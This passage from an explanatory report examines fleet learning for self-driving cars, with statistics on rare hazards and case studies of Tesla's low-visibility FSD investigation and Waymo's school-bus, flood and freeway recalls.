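All five can miss a hazard that neither the car nor the driver noticed. For example, FSD might fail to detect a child between two parked cars and drive past at full speed while the driver is looking in the mirror. If the child stays on the kerb, nobody brakes or takes over, and the shadow network may miss the child too because it was trained on much the same data. This could happen many times without being recorded before a child steps out.

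Engineers could also save clips at random and use a stronger network to search them for people the car failed to detect. This works for common failures but not for very rare ones. A ten-second clip from a car traveling at 36 mph covers a tenth of a mile, so an event that occurs once in 100 million miles appears in about one clip in a billion. A million random clips would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of including it.

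Triggers based on inconsistency in the software's output can close part of this gap. In Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. A trigger for several changes within a few seconds might well have picked up some of the jaywalkers Uber's test vehicles had met earlier, even if they never alarmed a safety driver.

### Waiting for one event in 100 million miles

If an event occurs at an average rate of *r* per mile and a fleet drives *m* miles a day, the average wait is 1/(*rm*) days. As with test miles, the fleet must drive for about three times as long to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the event at least once.

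Tesla wrote on X that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, in a post that NHTSA quoted in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). That is about 206 million miles a day, including miles driven without FSD. Owners drove a billion miles with FSD engaged in the first 50 days of 2026, according to Briefly's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles*. Tesla's robotaxi service, which started in Austin in June 2025, had driven only about 700,000 paid miles by early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The second row of the table assumes a robotaxi fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

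| Fleet | Miles per day | Average wait for the event | Time to a 95% chance | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's robotaxis | 3,000 | 91 years | 274 years | 0.01 |
| Larger robotaxi fleet | 570,000 | 175 days | 17 months | 2 |
| Teslas with FSD engaged | 20 million | 5 days | 15 days | 73 |
| All Teslas | 206 million | 12 hours | 35 hours | 750 |

How often a fleet encounters a rare hazard depends heavily on the fleet's size. A hazard that the smallest fleet in the table would encounter once in 91 years on average occurs about twice a day across all Tesla owners' cars.

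Tesla's post went further and concluded that FSD "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". This does not follow, because a customer's car may not record a rare event it encounters, and even if Tesla receives a recording, it may not change how the software drives.

### Why seeing it once is not enough

The 73 events a year that happen with FSD engaged would yield fewer than four usable examples (73 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) if a trigger fired in one case out of five, half of those recordings reached the company, and reviewers recognised the hazard in half of what arrived. For this hazard, a fleet driving 20 million miles a day would then provide only as many usable examples as one that drives 1 million miles a day and captures everything.

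One example is also very little to train on. The detector in the study by Cheng, Ye and colleagues needed 500 generated clips of trucks hauling trees to find most such trucks. A single clip among a million has almost no influence on a network. Engineers can repeat the clip many times during training, but then the network may learn to recognize only that truck in that light.

They also need cases that were not in the training data to test whether the repair works. Suppose the new network still fails in one case in ten. The chance that it handles *n* independent cases without a failure is 0.9^*n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 29. At fewer than four examples a year, collecting 29 takes about eight years.

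Even so, the first recording is very useful because it shows engineers what to look for. If they write a specific trigger that fires in nine cases out of ten, and reviewers recognise every recording that arrives, the yield rises to about 33 recordings a year. Engineers can also recreate the scene in a simulator, write a rule for it or restrict where the system drives. But if the tail is heavy, each fix removes only a tiny share of the risk. A fix that passes its tests may also fail after release, as Waymo's did with school buses.

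### Recordings that never arrive

Carmakers need triggers because they cannot collect everything. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* describes fleet-learning clips of several megabytes, which the cars collect "only in limited scenarios". If a 5-megabyte clip covered ten seconds, an hour of driving would produce 1.8 gigabytes. If 3.2 million cars each uploaded one hour a day, the total would be 5.8 petabytes a day, nearly four times the size of the 2021 training set.

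The clips in that training set averaged 1.5 gigabytes, hundreds of times Tesla's current figure for an upload. The formats may differ, but today's uploads are presumably either heavily compressed or limited to some of the cameras. Compression could remove faint details, such as the outline of a car in fog.

Privacy limits the collection as well. Owners have to opt in to fleet learning, and Tesla says it keeps data only as long as a purpose requires. The videos also show passers-by, who have not consented. Short retention protects owners and passers-by, but it means that an engineer who suspects a new hazard may not find it in old recordings and then has to write a trigger and wait for new ones.

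The data Tesla receives is a biased sample of what happens on the road. It comes from owners who share their data, in places where Tesla sells many cars, and drivers decide when to switch FSD on. Tesla acknowledges that a weak connection or low battery power may limit the data and that a recording may not capture an entire event. A remote road, for example, can expose a car to dust storms and also lack mobile coverage, which may limit the data Tesla receives about them.

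Some of the worst events may be missing too. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal warned that Tesla receives no automated report when a crash disables the car's communications, which had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The letter also criticises Tesla for counting a crash as an FSD crash only if FSD was active in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers a car into danger and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting a wall, Tesla's safety statistics would leave out that crash.

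Someone still has to act on the recordings that arrive. The senators cite a Reuters investigation in which former Tesla data labellers said they had repeatedly watched the cars fail to avoid construction zones and nearly hit children. Those recordings had passed through the first three steps of the loop, but the accounts do not show what Tesla's engineers did with them.

Finding particular events in company records can also be slow. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla said in January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to review by hand for a separate NHTSA investigation into traffic violations. At the rate Tesla gave, about 300 records a day, the review would take about four weeks.

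### Measuring how often things happen

Triggered clips cannot show how common a hazard is, because the triggers leave out nearly all uneventful driving. But ISO 21448 requires developers to know how often known hazardous scenarios occur, and whether a triggering condition is more likely in some scenarios than in others.

The second point can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose a car spends 1 per cent of its time driving into glare and 1 per cent closing in on slow traffic. If the two were independent, they would coincide in one moment out of 10,000. But commuters often drive into a low sun at rush hour. If the car is closing in on slow traffic for 10 per cent of its time in glare, the two coincide in one moment out of 1,000, ten times as often.

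Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, are developing a way to get these statistics from production cars. They use messages from the car's internal data network instead of video. These messages include the positions of detected vehicles, and the method combines them with a detailed map. The software first describes the drive in words, assigning each vehicle at every moment exactly one action along the lane, such as braking, and one across it, such as changing lanes. A program can then search these descriptions for a pattern, such as a car that cuts in and immediately slows down.

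The description in words does not show how dangerous the manoeuvre was, so the second stage adds numbers. The software fits an equation to each action:

*P*(*x*) = *a*₀*x*⁵ + *a*₁*x*⁴ + *a*₂*x*³ + *a*₃*x*² + *a*₄*x* + *a*₅

Here *x* is time and *P*(*x*) is the vehicle's position along or across the lane. A lane change needs two equations for the position across the lane, because the software starts measuring from the new lane once the vehicle's centre crosses the marking. The fitted speeds also have to add up to the distance the vehicle covered, since small errors would otherwise accumulate over a long drive.

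This saves a lot of bandwidth. If a car recorded a five-second action 20 times a second, six coefficients would replace 100 positions. The car would not have to send pictures of people either. Engineers can convert the result into a simulation and replay the drive.

So far, the researchers have presented a method, without fleet statistics or other findings about traffic. They work through one recorded drive, in which a car overtakes, cuts in and slows down. They had not yet decided which equations suit which actions, or how to represent the probabilities of all the variables together. For the second question, they were considering a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, with a probability attached to each dependence.

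Such a record would also omit anything that the sensors did not detect or that the vocabulary has no term for. A list of driving actions, for example, has no entry for a mattress sliding off a roof rack. Triggered video can show the mattress but not how often mattresses fall, so a carmaker that wants to know both what happens and how often needs both kinds of collection.

### Glare, fog and dust

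Even the company with the largest fleet may be slow to learn about a hazard as familiar to drivers as poor visibility. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four reported crashes in which Tesla's FSD was engaged and visibility was poor. By March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, with one death and one injury. The person who died was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The causes of the poor visibility included sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

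When Tesla began to remove radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that was supposed to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility, warned the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

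Software that only lists the objects it has detected can fail to distinguish a washed-out image from an empty road, because the list is empty in both cases. It needs a separate estimate of how far the cameras can see, or the car will keep its speed when the image is washed out.

The usual triggers also work poorly here. The old network and the shadow network receive the same washed-out image, so their outputs may well agree. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's view was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A driver who doesn't know this has no reason to take over, so the crash may be the first event that sets off a trigger.

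In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. It has also asked what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and how many correct detections it lost as a result. Uber had faced the same trade-off when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

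Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the improved version or which cars had it, and doubted that either version worked well enough. It was also looking into six more recent incidents that may be related.

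Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined. This matters for fleet learning because Tesla will find it even harder to identify drives in which a car went through a dust cloud without being able to see and hit nothing.

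Tesla maintains that cameras are sufficient. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of vision from glare. Elon Musk, the chief executive, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", although Tesla's website says that drivers must actively supervise the system. Musk argues against radar, saying that conflicting readings from different sensors confuse the software and create more risk than using a single kind of sensor.

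Conflicting sensor readings are useful for detecting poor visibility, although they cause difficulty when the software has to choose between them. If radar detects something solid where the cameras detect nothing, that is a reason to slow the car even if the software cannot determine which sensor is right. NHTSA has not concluded that the lack of radar caused the crashes. It has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras, but its letter does not include the document's findings.

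NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, which Electrek describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the individual crashes and the radar document. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* by 试驾备忘录 (2026), an AI-generated article published on the Chinese site Sina on 5 December, still treated the investigation as open. It also said that a November release of FSD had changed how the cars control their speed in bad weather.

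## School buses 2025–2026: violations after a software repair

When a school bus in the United States stops for children, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. Other drivers generally have to wait until the sign folds back. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo found a cause and had updated every affected car by 17 November, which should have completed one cycle of the fleet-learning loop. A year later, NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date.

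### How an update created the hazard

A feature in Waymo's software keeps its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. If the software classifies a car as blocking one, the car moves on. This helps when, for example, a city bus needs the space where the robotaxi has stopped.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. In its recall report, Waymo describes an error with four steps:

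1. The car slows or stops for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The new prediction method leads the software to conclude that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software ranks clearing the way above waiting.
4. The car drives on while the children's bus is still signalling.

The feature existed before the August release, but according to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with that release, because the old prediction method had not produced the false conclusion in step 2. Engineers who tested the new predictions and the old feature separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

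The update therefore turned a situation the cars had handled into an unknown hazardous scenario. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, but all of them were driven on earlier releases and so provided no evidence about this fault. A detector of unfamiliar objects would not have helped either, because the cars had recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly before they drove on.

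### From the first event to the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm folds back |
| 25 September | Date of the first of 12 related traffic citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers notice a rise in such events, find the cause and write a repair |
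| 17 October | NHTSA opens investigation PE25013 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides not to wait for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars in stages |
| 14 November | Date of the last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to file a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084 |

In Phoenix in 2023, Waymo started to install a repair nine days after two robotaxis hit the same pickup. This time it took 44 days from the first event. A car that passes a school bus without a collision may set off none of the usual triggers. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event of 22 September, but the company only later worked out that it was the first of a series.

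NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September, which the agency learned about from the media. A robotaxi came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

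It is unclear whether this was the event in Waymo's chronology. The date matches, but Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA describes one that stopped first. TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and its lights and stop sign were out of the car's view. If that explanation is right, the Atlanta car had a different problem from the one in the recall.

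Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped driving during school hours in Austin, whether it had a suitable software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, after looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

The December recall did not change the cars' software, because they had all received the repair in November. Accounts that list the November update and the recall as two failed attempts count the same software twice.

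### What the cameras in Austin recorded

The best independent evidence comes from Austin's school district, which fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. The cameras film robotaxis from outside, so they can record violations that the robotaxis' own software misses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers and now records just over 7,000.

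By 20 November 2025, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, according to Michigan Public (2025), a car drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

The district wrote that five of the 19 violations had come after 5 November, when Waymo told it that the update was in place. TechCrunch dates the same five to after 17 November, but that would put five violations in the three days before the letter, a sudden jump, so the earlier date is more plausible. Waymo had only begun to install the repair on 5 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software. The five violations are therefore weak evidence against the repair.

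The violations that followed are much stronger evidence. By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24, and every affected car had been running the new software for weeks.

In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that the company could also have put safety drivers back in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) in one of these ways would have reduced the danger even before anyone understood the fault.

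In early December, the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two robotaxis. Its transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards. Koopman's essay on edge cases cites a March 2026 Wired article on the district's effort as an example of training that may fail to fix a problem. However, neither Waymo nor the district has published whether the cars were running software trained on the test data when the later violations occurred, so the violations do not show that the data were useless.

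The NTSB opened its own investigation, HWY26FH007, on 23 January 2026. It later added a violation from 25 March, in which a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading children, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The November repair could not have removed the cause of one of the January violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

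After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Here the car stopped and asked for help, without concluding that it was blocking anyone. The remote agent gave a wrong answer, the kind of error that the last of Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance is meant to keep rare. The NTSB has not explained why. The agent may have had a poor view, or may have inferred from the passing cars that the bus was not signalling.

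The question also points to a weakness in the software. It needed help to interpret a school bus's signals when they were about as plain as they get, with two stop arms extended and lights flashing in clear daylight.

A robotaxi that stayed stopped would have held up mainly drivers whom Texas law also required to wait. At a dark traffic light, by contrast, every waiting car helps to block the junction. Waymo could therefore set much stricter conditions for driving on near a school bus, such as requiring two agents to answer separately or making the car wait until the bus's arms fold back. A bus that has broken down with its arms out would need an exception, but there is time to ask a second person.

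Other evidence for more than one cause is less direct. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations between May 2025 and early 2026, according to Education Week (2026). If any happened before the August release, that release cannot have caused them. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of such events, which suggests that some had happened before the increase. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars in Austin had not stopped at all, whereas the recall covers cars that were stopping or had stopped.

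### Did the repair cover too little?

A repair can also work in the situations engineers had in mind but fail in others that involve the same fault. Waymo changed its software so that it no longer prioritises clearing a path over waiting for a signalling school bus. The change only takes effect once the software recognises that the bus is signalling. If the lights are hard to see or the stop arm is at an odd angle, the old behaviour might return.

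Koopman suspects that the deeper reason is end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns to drive from sensor data and engineers write few separate rules that they could correct. He argues that this approach can produce sophisticated behaviour with little effort, but that it may be hard to find the training data that will remove unwanted behaviour. School buses would be a likely problem because a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He calls this speculation and leaves it to the NTSB to determine the cause.

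The recall report doesn't fit the idea well. It describes a prediction method, a feature for priority vehicles and an order of priorities that engineers could reverse within weeks, which suggests software with distinct parts. But a short legal filing may simplify a system that is largely learned, and learned components may still determine whether the software treats a bus as signalling. Nothing published so far traces a violation after 17 November to the fault that Waymo repaired.

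Replaying the recordings could settle much of this, as it did for Uber after Tempe. Engineers would run the repaired software on the sensor data from each later violation to see why the car drove on. If the software still classified the car as blocking the bus, the repair was too narrow. If it failed to detect the stop arm, or if the car stopped and then received a wrong answer, the violation had another cause. Waymo can do this, and NHTSA has asked it for most of the information needed, including the planned path, the predicted paths of other road users and an explanation of each decision.

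### What better reporting can explain

Some of the incidents after the repair may have been found only because more people were looking. NHTSA began its investigation in October 2025 with one media report. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to list every known case from the previous three years, including cars that passed a bus while its arm was only beginning to extend. By then, Atlanta's schools had told bus drivers to take extra care around Waymo cars. The request and the warning would raise the count even if the cars behaved no differently, though the request would have added old incidents as well as new ones.

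Austin's cameras were in place throughout, so its figures offer a rough check on whether better reporting explains the violations after the repair. Austin had 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school up to 20 November, or roughly three every two weeks. It had five more in the next five or so weeks of school, excluding holidays, or about one a week. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Better reporting therefore explains little of why violations continued in Austin after the repair.

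On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the repair was adequate and to find out what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents came after the repair, but without a rate, this doesn't show whether the repair helped. About eight weeks passed between the first incident and the end of the update, and about 35 weeks of school between the update and the query. If the repair had made no difference and NHTSA had counted incidents evenly throughout, about four fifths of them would have come afterwards. With even counting, a share of 55 per cent would mean a large improvement, and 95 per cent would mean that things had got worse.

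The public cannot tell which it was. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the totals in NHTSA's filing are confidential. They must include incidents that nobody outside Waymo and the agency has described, since most of the violations Austin had made public by January came before the repair. The statement does show that the hazard persisted after the repair.

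### Are human drivers worse?

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo, when it announced the recall, said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated the comparison in January and added that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). By Koopman's rough estimate, the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

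The two claims cannot both be right about the same period. Deciding between them requires Waymo's share of the vehicles that came upon a stopped bus, which neither includes. Austin's cameras record about 7,000 violations a year, so about 3,500 in the half school year to mid-January. Waymo's 24 were about 0.7 per cent of those. If Waymo's cars also made up 0.7 per cent of the vehicles that came upon a stopped bus, they committed violations at the same rate as other vehicles. Their rate was about a tenth of that if their share was 7 per cent, and about ten times as high if it was 0.07 per cent.

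Waymo told Carrier Management (2026) that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. Dividing the known violations by that number would understate the violation rate, because most of the known violations come from the one city where every bus has a camera, while the encounters come from all of Waymo's cities. Some of those encounters may also have been with buses that were driving normally rather than stopped.

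Human drivers set a low standard here. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus that the robotaxi did. Koopman objects that a person who broke this law dozens of times would probably lose their licence. The comparison is harsh because Waymo's software drives two million miles a week, but penalties do affect people and software differently. Austin's cameras and fines seem to work on people, since only about 2 per cent of those caught do it again. A fine does not change how Waymo's cars drive until its engineers find and fix the cause.

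### What would show that a repair works

A few tests without a violation would prove little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faulty software illegally passes one signalling bus in 500. In a four-hour session with 100 approaches, it would have an 82 per cent chance of making no mistake. By the same calculation as for test miles, ruling out such a rate takes about 1,500 approaches without a violation. This also applies to tests before a release, so a small set of school bus scenes could easily have missed the fault that Waymo introduced in August.

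A parking lot also lacks the traffic that may have triggered the fault. The software could classify the car as blocking "another priority vehicle" only if one was present or it falsely detected one. Recordings from real streets are better for this purpose, and Waymo's fleet could probably supply 1,500 suitable encounters within weeks.

It is harder to make sure that somebody notices every failure. If the software fails to detect a stop arm, it may also record the encounter as uneventful. Waymo could check its own records against Austin's cameras. If the cameras caught 20 violations and the company's monitoring had independently found 15 of them, the monitoring would be missing about a quarter, and Waymo could correct its figures for cities without cameras. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for related information: how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which software the car was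 running, whether it had called remote staff and how Waymo first learned of each incident.

Waymo's best public evidence is its statement in November 2026 that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. If accurate, this is some evidence of improvement. Between 20 November 2025 and 25 March 2026, Austin's buses recorded at least six violations in about 14 weeks of school. At that rate, there would have been about nine more in the following 21 weeks of school. Not every violation leads to a citation. NHTSA's filing lists only eight citations from Austin, while the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. If one in three violations leads to a citation, nine violations would have led to about three citations, and the chance of Waymo receiving none would have been about 5 per cent.

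So the cars have probably improved since the spring, after the repair that Waymo reported in its recall. Waymo has not said what it has changed since that repair. In November 2026, NHTSA still listed its query as open, and Koopman expected the NTSB to need one to two years for its final report.

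## Flooded roads and closed freeways in 2026

While engineers work on a fix, a company can narrow its cars' operational design domain (ODD) to keep them away from conditions they cannot handle. Waymo refused to do this for school buses in Austin, but did it for flooded roads and freeways in 2026. It imposed limits in as little as a day, but judging when to lift them was much harder. Its cars returned to freeways in June with new software, and by mid-November they had entered closed lanes at least 11 more times.

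### Detecting water and driving in

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, the software detected water that might be impassable, and the car slowed but still drove into it.

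The software had therefore recognised the hazard but responded inadequately. Slowing is a good first response to most doubtful obstacles, but it helps much less with water. Cameras and lidar mainly measure the surface, so a closer look may reveal little about the depth, and deep water is dangerous even at low speed. The car has to stop or turn off before it reaches the water. Stopping from 40 mph takes about 33 metres on a dry road, assuming half a second of delay and firm braking, and more on a wet one.

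Waymo gives no cause in the filing, but it limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the software accounted for the danger of stopping in fast traffic. Most water on a road is harmless, so a car that stopped whenever it detected a possible flood would often face that danger needlessly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars meet 1,000 harmless wet stretches for every impassable one, and that the software flags one harmless stretch in 50 as possibly impassable. A car that stopped at every flag would make 20 needless stops for each flood it avoided. Stopping would still be the better rule if driving into a flood did more than 21 times as much harm as stopping, which is plausible because a flood can drown the passengers.

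### Limits by weather and map

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where its cars were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. These restrictions made a car less likely to reach floodwater but did not change how it would respond once there. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

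Limits for particular roads also depend on somebody predicting where the water will be. A blocked drain can flood a street that has never flooded before, and a creek can rise after rain that fell miles away. About a month after the San Antonio incident, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes this to extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman also counts flooding among the problems that came back after Waymo had announced a quick fix. Neither source gives dates or numbers for the later floods, but since Waymo suspended service in four whole cities, it had evidently stopped relying on limits for particular roads.

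Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. In a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. No such report appears to have come out by early December. Until the software responds better to water, Waymo has to pause service in more places than will flood, as it did in San Francisco before the November storm.

### Thirteen entries into freeway works

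| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars enter planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins to review the events and restricts freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install a software update |
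| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause in its other freeway markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. The construction zones were "pre-planned", so people knew about the closures beforehand, but the cars did not have that information. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' "awareness and response to freeway closures". Koopman takes this to mean measures such as keeping cars out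 of construction zones marked on their maps.

The restriction had ended by 18 May, when seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police chased one of the cars, which had a couple on board, through a construction zone.

Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Koopman suggests that a car might, for example, have used the closed lane to get round a traffic jam. If the priorities were wrong, the software could have detected the cones and still sent the car between them, much as it ranked clearing the way above waiting for a school bus. Better recognition would not fix that error. Waymo does not break down the seven entries by cause.

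All 13 entries happened on three days. Unlike the tow truck in Phoenix in 2023, a coned-off lane doesn't move, so if several cars entered the same closure, a prompt report from the first could have kept the others away.

### The June repair

After the May entries, Waymo suspended freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Its Safety Board discussed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. In the version of the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Waymo described them in the 2 July version.

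The update was meant to address both stated causes by making the software better at recognising freeway construction zones and giving a higher priority to staying out of them. A car would also slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might already be in such a zone. Outside the software, Waymo improved its information about planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

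Slowing down inside the zone is a useful backup because it reduces the danger to road workers even if the car should not be there. But the changes to the car's behaviour take effect only if it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so they do not help if it misses both the closure and the works behind it.

### What happened in November

The next publicised entry into a closed freeway was on 5 November, when three cars drove onto a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. It moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

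On 6 November, Waymo also updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice that Wilkins quotes. On 9 November, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. These may be the entries that Potter dates to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places the Burlingame entries in the previous week, which fits 9 November better. If Waymo's date is right, at least three cars entered a closed lane after the latest fix.

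California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then restricted Waymo's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Its other rides continued.

One of the two recalls of 19 November, 26E086, covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo told Reuters that these events caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

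The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The fault resembles those in Tempe and the Cruise crash, where software lost track of information about a person it had detected moments before. A car should obey an order to stop until somebody withdraws it, even if the officer is out of view. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

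Vehicle counts differ between press reports partly because there are several recalls. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles of Waymo's fifth and sixth generations. The June freeway recall covered 3,871, all of the fifth generation, since the newer cars could not yet drive on freeways without a person. Each November recall covers 4,488 vehicles of both generations, according to Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles for November, but that figure probably comes from the June recall.

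### One kind of closure or all of them

A repair can fail because it covers only the variants engineers have seen, or because it does not work reliably even on those. The November events suggest both happened.

The traffic break was a new variant, with no cones, signs or construction crew. Only the movement of the patrol cars showed that nobody should pass. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That condition fits the police chase in May but not a traffic break on an open freeway, so the improvement may never have applied.

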